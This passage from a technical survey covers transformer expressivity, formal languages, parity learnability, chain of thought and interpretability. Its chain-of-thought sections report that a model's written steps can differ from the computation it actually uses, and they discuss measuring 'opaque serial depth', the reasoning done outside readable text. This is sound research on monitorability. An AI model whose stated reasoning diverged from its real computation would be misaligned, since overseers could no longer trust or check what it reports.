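The last column ignores constant factors. The bounds also assume that some heads can attend to the whole string. If every head can attend only to earlier positions, as in most language models, the constructions need $N$ times as much padding.

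Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with repeated layers and padding, but the padding grew only in proportion to $N$, so they didn't test the general construction. The best of five runs scored 87% on brackets of two types, compared with 83% for ordinary transformers, and 72% on palindromes, compared with 68%. The largest gain, from 67% to 75%, was on evaluating logical formulas with the operators written last. They had proved that repeated layers are enough for that task without padding, and the trained networks did equally well with and without padding.

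The theorem is of limited use for predicting mechanisms. Researchers shouldn't expect to find a trillion-cell workspace in an ordinary language model, so the model must rely on something that makes its particular inputs easier, such as limited nesting depth or little ambiguity.

### Copying

Copying a string is a context-sensitive task, one level above parsing in Chomsky's hierarchy. But an induction head is enough to do it if no symbol repeats, as in the program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted.

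If symbols repeat, the network has to match more than one of them to find its place. Suppose it is copying "abac" and has written "aba". In the original, the first "a" is followed by "b" and the second by "c", but "ba" occurs only once, so the next symbol is "c".

A longer match makes the lookup more reliable. In a random string over $s$ symbols, two given positions have the same $k$ preceding symbols with probability $s^{-k}$. A string of length $n$ has about $n^2/2$ pairs of positions, so the expected number of confusions is about

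$$\frac{n^2}{2s^k}$$

For a 100-bit string, matching the last 20 bits gives about 0.005 expected confusions. For a 1,000-bit string, it gives about 0.5, and the network would have to match around 27 bits to get back to 0.005. The length the network can copy therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits it matches. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length.

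Matching a fixed number of symbols can fail when strings aren't random. If a string starts with fifty 0s followed by a 1, a run of twenty 0s matches in dozens of places, so the network can't use the match to determine when to write the 1. It could instead find the right position by attending back a distance equal to the string's length. But that distance varies between strings, so a network that has learned to do this only for short strings may fail on longer ones.

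Recurrent networks have a different problem, which is lack of space. After reading the string, the network has to reproduce it from its state alone. If the state has $b$ bits, it can take at most $2^b$ values, so the network can copy at most $2^b$ different strings. There are $s^n$ strings of length $n$, and copying all of them requires

$$b \ge n \log_2 s$$

A fixed-size state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, enough to store about 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 in the best case. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a separate vector for every position, so its memory grows with the string. In experiments, Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned artificial copying tasks more efficiently and generalized better than networks with a fixed-size state. They found a similar gap in pretrained language models.

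### Crossing dependencies

An earlier set of experiments had the opposite result. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, studied the mildly context-sensitive languages, a class between the context-free and the context-sensitive languages. Linguists proposed this class in the 1980s because of sentences like those in Swiss German, where a series of nouns can come before the verbs that go with them, in the same order. The links between nouns and verbs then cross, which context-free grammars can't describe in general. Mildly context-sensitive languages allow such crossings and not much more.

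Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld paired each crossing language with a nested counterpart. The table gives average accuracy at the training lengths and on longer strings. For the first two languages, each half had up to 11 symbols in training and 12 in the longer strings. For the other two, $n$ and $m$ went up to 50 in training, and at least one of them was between 51 and 100 in the longer strings.

| Language | Class | Transformer | LSTM |
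|---|---|---|---|
| A string and its reverse | Context-free | 99.5% → 50.4% | 97.8% → 96.0% |
| A string and its copy | Mildly context-sensitive | 99.5% → 51.3% | 97.2% → 95.7% |
| $a^n b^m c^m d^n$ (nested) | Context-free | 100% → 98.0% | 100% → 100% |
| $a^n b^m c^n d^m$ (crossing) | Mildly context-sensitive | 100% → 92.3% | 100% → 99.2% |

The LSTMs' success with copies is consistent with the limit on recurrent memory. Twelve bits take up little memory, and the networks only had to distinguish copies from random strings. A network that compared only the first four symbols of each half would accept every copy and reject 15 out of 16 random strings, for an accuracy of about 97%.

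The transformers' results on the last two languages come from networks without positional encodings. With the standard encodings, accuracy on the longer crossing strings was only 7.2%. The encodings hurt more than they help here because the network can solve both languages by comparing counts, without using exact positions.

The language class makes little difference in this table, since each crossing language behaves much like its nested counterpart for both architectures. For transformers, the large difference is between the first two languages, which require matching individual symbols, and the last two, which require only counts.

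In the best transformers, some attention heads lined up the two halves of a string whether the second half was a copy or a reversal of the first, and only the direction differed. A textbook machine would use a tape for copies and a stack for reversals. In these heads, each symbol attended most strongly to its counterpart in the other half 93.4% of the time for copies and 94.8% for reversals. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld picked these heads because their patterns were clear, and didn't intervene on them. If these heads helped with halves of up to 11 symbols, they no longer did at 12.

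## What decides which of several possible mechanisms is learned?

Networks tend to learn whichever mechanism training can reach most easily, and the language class alone doesn't determine which one that is. For parity, training can fail to find a mechanism even though one exists. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 strings, but the networks failed to fit even their training data. Limits on expressivity concern strings of unlimited length, so this failure suggests a problem with optimization. Liu and colleagues' transformers did fit parity on 100-bit strings, but their training data included the correct state after every symbol.

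### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of single-symbol changes that flip its output. On the string 10110, parity has sensitivity 5 because changing any of the five bits flips the output. Majority has sensitivity 3 because changing any of the three 1s to a 0 leaves the 1s in the minority, while changing a 0 to a 1 keeps them in the majority.

The table covers all 32 strings of five bits.

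| Number of 1s | Strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The average sensitivity is 5 for parity and 20 × 3/32 = 1.875 for majority. The gap widens with length, because the average grows in proportion to $n$ for parity but only to $\sqrt{n}$ for majority. On strings of 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

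### Why sensitive solutions are hard to reach

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect sensitivity to the shape of the loss. In a long string, one symbol barely changes an attention average, as in cycle navigation, but a network that computes parity has to turn this tiny difference into the opposite answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which magnifies small differences when the spread it divides by is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin proved that

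$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{S_n}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $S_n$ is the average sensitivity, $B$ measures the magnification by layer normalization, $C$ depends mainly on the size of the weights, and $H$ is the number of heads. For parity, $S_n = n$, so the right-hand side keeps growing with length and the network needs ever larger weights or more magnification. For majority, it doesn't grow.

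Strong magnification is fragile because a slight random change to the weights usually alters the near-zero spread, which reduces the magnification and changes the output. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random step in the weights. For a wide network that computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness on very long strings is close to 1 or higher, however small the step. A network that always outputs 0 would have a squared error of 1, so the step leaves the parity network with about that much error or more. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points, and gradient descent has little to guide it towards them.

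In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with length for parity, while for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At 25 bits, sharpness on parity jumped during training just as the loss suddenly fell. These measurements come only from runs that learned the task.

The same bias affects which function a network learns when several fit the data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the learned function was less sensitive than the true one, and its sensitivity was lower when there were fewer training strings. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a related bias in experiments on noisy parity, where transformers trained on data containing a shortcut often fail to learn a more complex feature that would lower the loss further.

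Other tasks share parity's problem. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected as tasks whose sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length.

Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem concerns only very long strings and transformers in which every position attends to the whole input, and that it describes the loss surface but not the path training takes across it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the result by counting the strings for which changing any one bit leaves the function's output the same. If a function has too few such strings (parity has none), the weights that compute it on long strings occupy zero volume, so random initialization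 almost never lands on them.

But the function that returns the first bit has none either, and its average sensitivity is only 1. The theorem rules it out on long enough strings, yet Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers easily learn functions of a few fixed positions and generalize from strings of 32 bits to strings of 256. A theorem about arbitrarily long strings can evidently rule out a function that transformers compute correctly at every length tested.

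There may be obstacles other than sharp minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies parity in tensor networks, a different kind of model, under conditions where the loss has no misleading local minima. Training can still reach a point where the model has half-learned parity and every downhill path starts out extremely flat.

### How often a task appears in the data

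A network may also fail to learn part of a task because that part is rare in its training data. This is hard to test. Consider an automaton that generates either a string of a's or a string that starts with b and contains an odd number of b's. Raising the probability of the second branch gives the network more training examples of parity, but it also changes other properties of the data, such as the average string length. If the network then improves, we don't know which change was responsible.

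Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, separated these effects with a new sampling method. For each state of the automaton, the method computes the probability of every possible number of future visits to a chosen target. It then draws each symbol according to how many visits remain. This let the researchers vary the number of visits exactly while holding fixed the number of strings and the mix of automata they came from. They measured the gap between the network's and the automaton's next-symbol probabilities at the target, because an average over the whole language could hide a failure there.

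For comparison, they also ran the usual kind of study, using whatever counts ordinary sampling produced. On random automata with 50 states, this made networks seem to get worse at a symbol as it became more frequent, up to about 250 occurrences. When the researchers set the count themselves, the error instead fell as the count rose. Ordinary sampling gave a misleading trend because the automata that rarely produced the symbol happened to be easier to learn.

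As parity examples became more common on the automaton with the parity branch, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. More examples didn't close the gap between the architectures, at least in this range. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size and present the comparison as an illustration of their method.

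### How many examples a counting program needs

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) derives how many training examples are enough to learn a task that has a C-RASP program. It assumes that a narrow transformer with one head per layer can run the program, and that every weight takes one of $Q$ possible values. A larger network contains the narrow one whenever $M$ particular weights have suitable values, whatever the other weights are. Random weights therefore produce a correct network with probability at least $Q^{-M}$.

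Their learner guesses. It draws all the weights at random, checks the network against the training examples, and starts again until it finds one that makes no errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result has an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(M\log Q + 3\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

For a given program, $M$ is proportional to the network's depth times its width, while the total number of weights grows with depth times width squared. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the bound, whereas a bound based on every weight would quadruple. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply their bound to the program for one type of bracket, which they write with seven operations and nine variables.

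The paper reports no experiments, and its learner is very different from gradient descent. The bound concerns the number of examples needed and ignores the time needed to find a solution, which might take on the order of $Q^M$ guesses. For parity, finding a solution seems to be harder than getting enough examples. The bound also applies to new strings from the training distribution, whereas the bounds of Henry and colleagues apply to longer strings.

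### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task on which two rules fit the training data perfectly. Transformers had to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets of one type. In the training data, the strings to accept were all correctly nested, and the strings to reject all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could check the nesting or only compare the two counts. Its answer on a string such as "))((" shows which rule it learned, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

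Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 accepted any string that began with "(", although that rule would have failed on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learn this rule early in training and later suppress it only on strings like those they were trained on.

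They then tried to predict each network's rule using only its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads that, at the end of the string, consistently separated violations (positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones) from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Of the networks that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a head.

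Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, the presence of the head ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the network's settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). But for combinations of depth and weight decay that were missing from the data used to fit the predictor, the settings were right only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 73% for the head. Examining attention is therefore most useful when nobody has already trained and tested similar networks. It was also somewhat informative among 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds, where the presence of a similar head ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time.

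A head can be a good predictor of the rule a network learns without being part of the mechanism that implements it. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions, which lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, networks with a head that attended to violations became worse at the nesting rule, as one would expect if the head helped to implement it, but networks with a head that attended to the other positions became better at it. This second type of head predicts the nesting rule but interferes with it. Some heads also changed type between familiar and new strings, so an intervention on familiar strings can be misleading about what a head does on other strings.

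*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task with large models that do mathematics, which is to predict whether a model that solves a problem will also solve altered versions of it. On an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What else a prediction needs

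The bracket networks also provide direct measurements of what changes the learned rule when the task stays the same.

| What differed | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| One, two or three layers | 61, 0 and 5 networks out of 90 followed the counting rule perfectly |
| Two or four heads per layer | No significant difference |
| Weight decay, in one-layer networks | With it, all 60 learned the counting rule; without it, 18 of 30 used the first symbol |
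| Initial weights or order of the data | Accuracy on the nesting rule changed by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case |
| LSTM or transformer | No LSTM learned the counting rule, and all scored above 60% on the nesting rule |

Theory predicts part of the effect of depth. The C-RASP program for nested brackets needs two layers, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Theory doesn't explain why three-layer networks learned the counting rule more often than two-layer ones. Weight decay favoured the counting rule in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule in those with two. The influence of data order is consistent with the split between associative and parity-associative models in state tracking.

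Position encoding affects length generalization. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with nine encodings and found that different tasks needed different ones. Using the best network for each task, they found that membership in C-RASP matched whether the network generalized to longer inputs on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any of the six other theories they tested. One of the three exceptions was a single lookup of the kind an induction head performs. It has no C-RASP program, but small transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs.

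Both proofs and measurements show that the training distribution affects what a network learns. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of the bits at $k$ hidden positions in a longer string. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) recounts a proof that no gradient method with finite precision can learn this in polynomial time from uniformly random strings. If the bits are imbalanced in a certain way, the data reveal which positions matter, and even a one-layer transformer can learn the task. The order of training matters too. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to output the parity in a single step if it first trains on written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually remove.

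There is less evidence on optimizers. Li and colleagues varied only one optimizer setting, weight decay, in the bracket networks, so their results don't show whether a different optimizer would have favoured a different rule.

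## What changes when a model writes out intermediate steps?

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can take as many steps in sequence as it writes tokens, so its number of layers no longer limits the total. This lets it, in principle, track five objects through any series of swaps. But what it learns often fails on inputs longer than those in training, and the steps it writes aren't always the ones it uses to compute the answer.

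Within a single pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a result from the last layer can't go back into the first. But a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the model writes a result down, its first layer can use that result in the next pass. Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought.

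### What each number of steps adds

The table combines theorems from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. In every row, the input has length $n$ and the model has a fixed number of layers and log precision.

| Written steps | What the transformer can recognize | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
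| None | At most TC0 | None |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most TC0 | None |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones | For the regular languages: averaging hard attention, and layer normalization that can act on part of a vector |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | As above, and no position attends to itself |
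| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can recognize | Softmax attention |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few possible chains of that length. With two symbols, a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens has only $n$ possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and output the corresponding answer.

A model that repeats its layers $\log n$ times without writing anything can track any finite automaton, which makes it more powerful than a model that writes out $\log n$ steps. Each repetition updates a whole vector at every position, while a written step passes on only one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls this repetition "latent thought".

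With a linear number of steps, the transformer can write the automaton's state after each symbol. To take the next step, it needs the next input symbol and the last state, which is the token it has just written. An MLP can then look up the new state.

The difficult part is finding the right input symbol. Attention produces averages, so a count $x$ appears as $x/i$ at position $i$, and the same count looks different at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by applying layer normalization to four numbers:

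$$\phi(x, y) = \text{layernorm}(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y), \qquad \phi(x/i,\, 1/i) = \phi(x, 1)$$

The normalization cancels the denominator, so a head can match two counts wherever they come from.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make different assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Their transformers store each number in a constant number of bits and write the output of one circuit gate per step, so $T$ steps can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates. The weights may differ for each input length. The paper also proves that, with log precision and vectors whose size may grow polynomially with $n$, a transformer that writes $T$ steps has the same power as a circuit with about $T$ gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. Each step is therefore still subject to the limit on a single pass.

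### Tracking five swaps

Suppose that objects A to E start in places 1 to 5 and the model reads five swaps. It can write the new order after each one:

| Swap | Places exchanged | Written order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | E B D A C |

Each line depends only on the line above and one swap, so computing a line takes no more layers in a series of 5,000 swaps than in a series of five.

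To answer in one pass, the model has to combine the swaps inside its layers. With the associative algorithm from the section on state tracking, the last position first merges swaps 4 and 5 into "exchange 3 with 4 and 2 with 5". Another position merges swaps 2 and 3 into "exchange 2 with 3 and 1 with 5". The second round merges these two results, and the third adds swap 1, which gives E B D A C. Five swaps take three rounds, and 5,000 take thirteen. This calculation doesn't use the order after swap 3, so a researcher would not find that order in it.

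Li and colleagues trained transformers with few layers on sequences of reorderings of five objects. Those that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one object out of five. Those trained to write the intermediate results did well. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions but couldn't read them back. It also failed, so the extra training labels don't explain the improvement.

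Li and colleagues also held the networks that wrote out steps to a slightly stricter standard, counting a chain as correct only if the network predicted every step. Still, deeper transformers can handle moderate lengths without writing out steps, as those of Liu and colleagues did on sequences of 100 updates.

### Why the content of the steps matters

Written steps also help transformers learn parity, even though some transformers can express it without them. The steps seem to help by reducing sensitivity, since each written parity depends only on the previous one and the current bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much more favorable bound on learning parity with written steps than without.

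*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* shows that if each head attends to a single position, computing parity takes a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input length. The same is true of every regular language outside AC0. The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that every head attends to them. With a shorter chain of steps, the answer would then no longer depend on the remaining symbols, but parity depends on every symbol. The proof doesn't cover soft attention, and Chiang and Cholak hand-built a soft-attention network that computes parity without writing any intermediate steps.

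In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third parity. Writing rows of dots instead helped much less, even when the rows were much longer than the input. Extra tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but dots don't carry a result from one step to the next.

### An automaton in the last layers

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of GPT-2-style transformers that had learned to write the state after each update. It uses three groups with 60 elements each, including A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

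Transformers that wrote out states and were trained on only one type of update, such as reorderings that cycle three objects, generalized perfectly when tested on all types together. LSTMs trained on the same updates didn't. Each type of update can produce every state by itself, so the test introduced new mixtures of updates but no new states. A network that had learned a pattern in the updates and ignored the written states would probably have failed.

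Zhang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts that lead to different next states, replacing the output of one MLP or attention head at a time. The first MLP mattered at the position of the next update, and the late MLPs mattered at the last position, where the model had just written the previous state. Some attention heads carried the update from its position to the last one. When the researchers blocked access to the update's position, a probe at the last position could no longer identify the update. This mechanism is close to Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, in which attention fetches the next symbol and an MLP looks up the new state.

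Zhang and colleagues then tried to assign individual MLP neurons to states. An update and a previous state can be paired in 3,600 ways, and 60 of these lead to each next state. For every neuron, they multiplied its activation on each pair by how strongly the neuron promotes that pair's correct next state. They took the 60 pairs with the highest products and assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of them led to it. This method assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, and for 15.5%, all 60 pairs led to the assigned state.

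These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the score already contains the correct next state. A neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 pairs would match one state perfectly because its output favors that state. The activations themselves are better evidence. About 80% of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct next state. Prompts activated almost the same neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones when they led to different states. However, the patching replaced whole layers and heads, so it doesn't show that these neurons determine the answer.

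### Missing and wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on chains with some states left out at random. A probe at the last position could decode the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the next state prevented the probe from decoding the one after it. These networks seem to compute unwritten updates one after another in successive layers, which is the sequential algorithm that Li, Guo and Andreas had found no sign of in models that answer directly.

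The network evidently relied on the last state it had written to predict the next one. It still predicted the next state almost perfectly when an earlier state in the chain was wrong but the latest one was right, whereas accuracy fell to 1.7% when the latest state was wrong.

Training on chains with a wrong latest state raised that accuracy to 89.6% but also changed the mechanism. The network now recovered the true state from its activations at an earlier position, so the state it uses can differ from the one in the text. When the researchers blocked access to that position in the last layer, a probe on that layer could no longer read the correct next state.

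None of this made the networks work on much longer inputs. After training on up to 20 updates, a transformer got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM got every sequence right at all three lengths.

### Why longer chains fail

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that this weakness is partly a theoretical limit. They require the idealized learner from the section on length generalization to work at every length. If the chain uses a fixed, finite alphabet, this learner can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it writes.

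The proof considers a C-RASP program that writes the chain. The program can use a few symbols near the end of the input directly, but it can use the rest only through a fixed number of counts. No count can exceed the input length, so the number of possible combinations of counts is polynomial in that length. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table, without writing the chain. So unless TC0 = NC1, this learner cannot learn to track five objects, even though suitable weights exist. The theorem does not rule out a network succeeding on inputs somewhat longer than those in training.

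Kraus and colleagues identify two reasons networks struggle to write long chains. The network has to keep finding its place in the input, which is hard when the same symbols recur. It also has to find the latest value of something it may have written many times, which is the flip-flop problem again.

Their remedy for the first is to give every input symbol a unique label, called a signpost, which the network can match. For the second, the chain records both the old and the new value whenever something changes. In the example above, the entries for place 2 would be B→A, A→C and C→B. The network can then compute a balance for each object:

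$$\text{balance} = \text{initially there (1 or 0)} + \text{changes to it} - \text{changes from it}$$

The balance is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for B and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for A and C, so B is in place 2. Computing these balances requires only counting, whereas if the chain recorded only the new values, the network would have to find the last one. Kraus and colleagues prove that with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. A machine with one tape needs four written tokens per step. A real model needs only a limited number of signposts because its context window is limited.

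They tested these formats on transformers with 25 million parameters, training on lengths up to 30 and testing on lengths up to 60. On parity, networks failed on longer strings if they wrote a state after every bit, but remained accurate if they wrote one only when the parity changed. On swaps of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs. With training lengths up to 50, only one run on the five-object task generalized.

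### Interpreting the text and the network together

When a model writes out its steps, part of the mechanism is in the text, so a complete explanation must cover both the text and the computation in each forward pass. For a long series of swaps, a researcher should expect to find a method for making one update in each pass and the sequence of states in the text.

Readers can infer the wrong method from the written steps alone. For the string 1101, the parity chain of Kraus and colleagues is "even, odd, even, odd". The C-RASP program they give for it alternates between the two words until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. It never visits the bits one by one, although the chain looks like the output of an automaton reading the 1s in order.

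Reading the mechanism from the text also requires that the computation uses the written steps. Researchers can test this by changing a written state and checking whether the next state follows from the changed one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the drop in accuracy to 1.7% shows that the original network depended on the written state, but it doesn't show which state the network produced instead. The network trained on wrong states would often fail this test, because it could ignore the change.

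How much a model could compute without writing anything down depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring this by the length of the longest computational path that doesn't pass through interpretable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that in models with public weights, its version of this measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

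Other architectures could change that. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises its text over repeated rounds. The paper estimates that the model's opaque serial depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate text is interpretable, and 28.6 times if it isn't.

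## Can class membership limit what interpretability should look for?

Class membership can limit which mechanisms interpretability researchers should look for, but it mainly determines which inputs a correct network must distinguish, not how the network distinguishes them. Researchers can use a result about a class to rule out mechanisms, identify the distinctions every correct mechanism must make, or form hypotheses. These uses require different amounts of evidence, and the first two are weaker for transformers than they seem.

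### Ruling mechanisms out

If TC0 and NC1 are different, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects exactly through sequences of swaps of every length. That would rule out any explanation in which such a transformer correctly combines the swaps in a single pass, however many there are.

The result places few limits on how one network handles inputs up to some maximum length, because a finite table can hold the answers for any finite set of inputs. For three updates from S5, the table has $120^3$ entries, or about 1.7 million, which a large network could conceivably memorize. No network could memorize the table for 100 updates, but a network could merge the updates in a tree or track only their parity, as trained transformers do. The theorem allows all of these methods, since each fails or gives only part of the answer on longer inputs.

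We can learn more about a particular network from limits on size. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies index lookup, where a model reads $N$ symbols and then a position, and has to output the symbol at that position. As with copying, a recurrent network has to keep the whole string in its state, which takes at least $N$ bits if the symbols are bits. A recurrent network with 64 units of 16 bits each has 1,024 bits of state, so it can't do the task for every string once $N$ exceeds 1,024.

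The matching result for one-layer transformers is much looser. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that these need a size proportional to the input length to recognize brackets of bounded depth, although a recurrent network of constant size can do it. The proof imagines that two people, Alice and Bob, each hold some of the symbols. They can work out a one-layer transformer's answer by exchanging

$$3m(p + \log N)H$$

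bits, where $m$ is the width, $p$ the number of bits per number and $H$ the number of heads. With a width of 64, 16-bit numbers and four heads, that is about 20,000 bits for a string of 1,000 brackets. But with one type of bracket, such a string contains only 1,000 bits, so Alice could simply send Bob her whole share. This argument can't exclude even such a small network until the strings are almost 50,000 symbols long.

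The bound concerns recognition, whereas the one-layer network that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled only had to predict the next bracket in valid strings, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem.

### What a correct recognizer has to distinguish

John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave an exact answer to this question in the late 1950s. Two prefixes $x$ and $y$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if every continuation $z$ has the same effect on both:

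$$xz \in L \iff yz \in L$$

Two prefixes belong to different classes if at least one continuation makes one string valid and the other invalid. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many of these classes, and its smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each.

Take brackets of two types, nested at most four deep. The prefixes "(" and "[](" are equivalent because they leave the same bracket open. The prefixes "([" and "[[" are not, since "])" completes the first but not the second. In general, two valid prefixes are equivalent if and only if they leave the same brackets open in the same order. Counting these lists, as the first section did for depth three, gives

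$$1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$$

Prefixes that have already broken a rule form one more class, because no continuation can make them valid. That gives 31 live classes and one dead class.

A recurrent network needs a different state for each of the 32 classes, because only its state carries information from the prefix to the rest of the run. If it had only 31 states, two prefixes from different classes would lead to the same state. The network would give both the same answer after a continuation that separates them, and one answer would be wrong. Since $2^5 = 32$, a recurrent recognizer needs at least five bits of state. A network that only has to continue valid strings doesn't need the dead class, but 31 classes still require five bits.

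These five bits can take different forms. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) compares a network that has roughly one hidden unit for every possible list of open brackets with one that stores the list itself, as a stack spread over its units. For two bracket types nested four deep, the stack takes eight units in an LSTM, so a small network has room for either design. For 100,000 types nested three deep, the stack takes 150 units and the other design about $10^{20}$. The size of the network, rather than the class of the language, then makes the stack clearly the better guess.

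A network can also have more states than the task requires. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a simple RNN on the parity of strings of up to ten bits and extracted an automaton from it throughout training. At first, the automaton was a tree with separate states for different prefixes. States then merged until only finitely many were left, and the network generalized to strings of up to 10,000 bits. All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged agreed on every possible future output, so the network never merged prefixes that required separate states. But some equivalent short prefixes can stay separate, as the paper's theory predicts. The Myhill–Nerode theorem therefore gives only a minimum number of states. This is consistent with the RNN of Delétang and colleagues, which had four clusters for parity although two would be enough.

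### Why a transformer need not store the class

In index lookup, any two different strings of $N$ bits belong to different classes, because a query for a position where they differ gives different answers. But a transformer doesn't have to store all $N$ bits at any one position. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that performs the task with width and precision that grow only with $\log N$. Each position stores its own symbol and a code for its place in the string. Attention then finds the code that matches the query and copies the symbol stored there.

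The same is true of brackets. Sharma and colleagues used a language with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. It has about $10^{13}$ classes, so a recurrent recognizer would need 44 bits of state. The lookup in their transformers needs only the type of the matching bracket, which takes fewer than five bits.

The transformer as a whole must still give different outputs for two prefixes once a continuation separates them, but it can attend to the prefix and compute the difference at that point. If a probe can't decode the class at the end of the prefix, that isn't evidence that the network lacks a correct method.

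Some transformers store more than they need to predict the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. A "belief state" is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and it determines the probabilities of all possible futures. One process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

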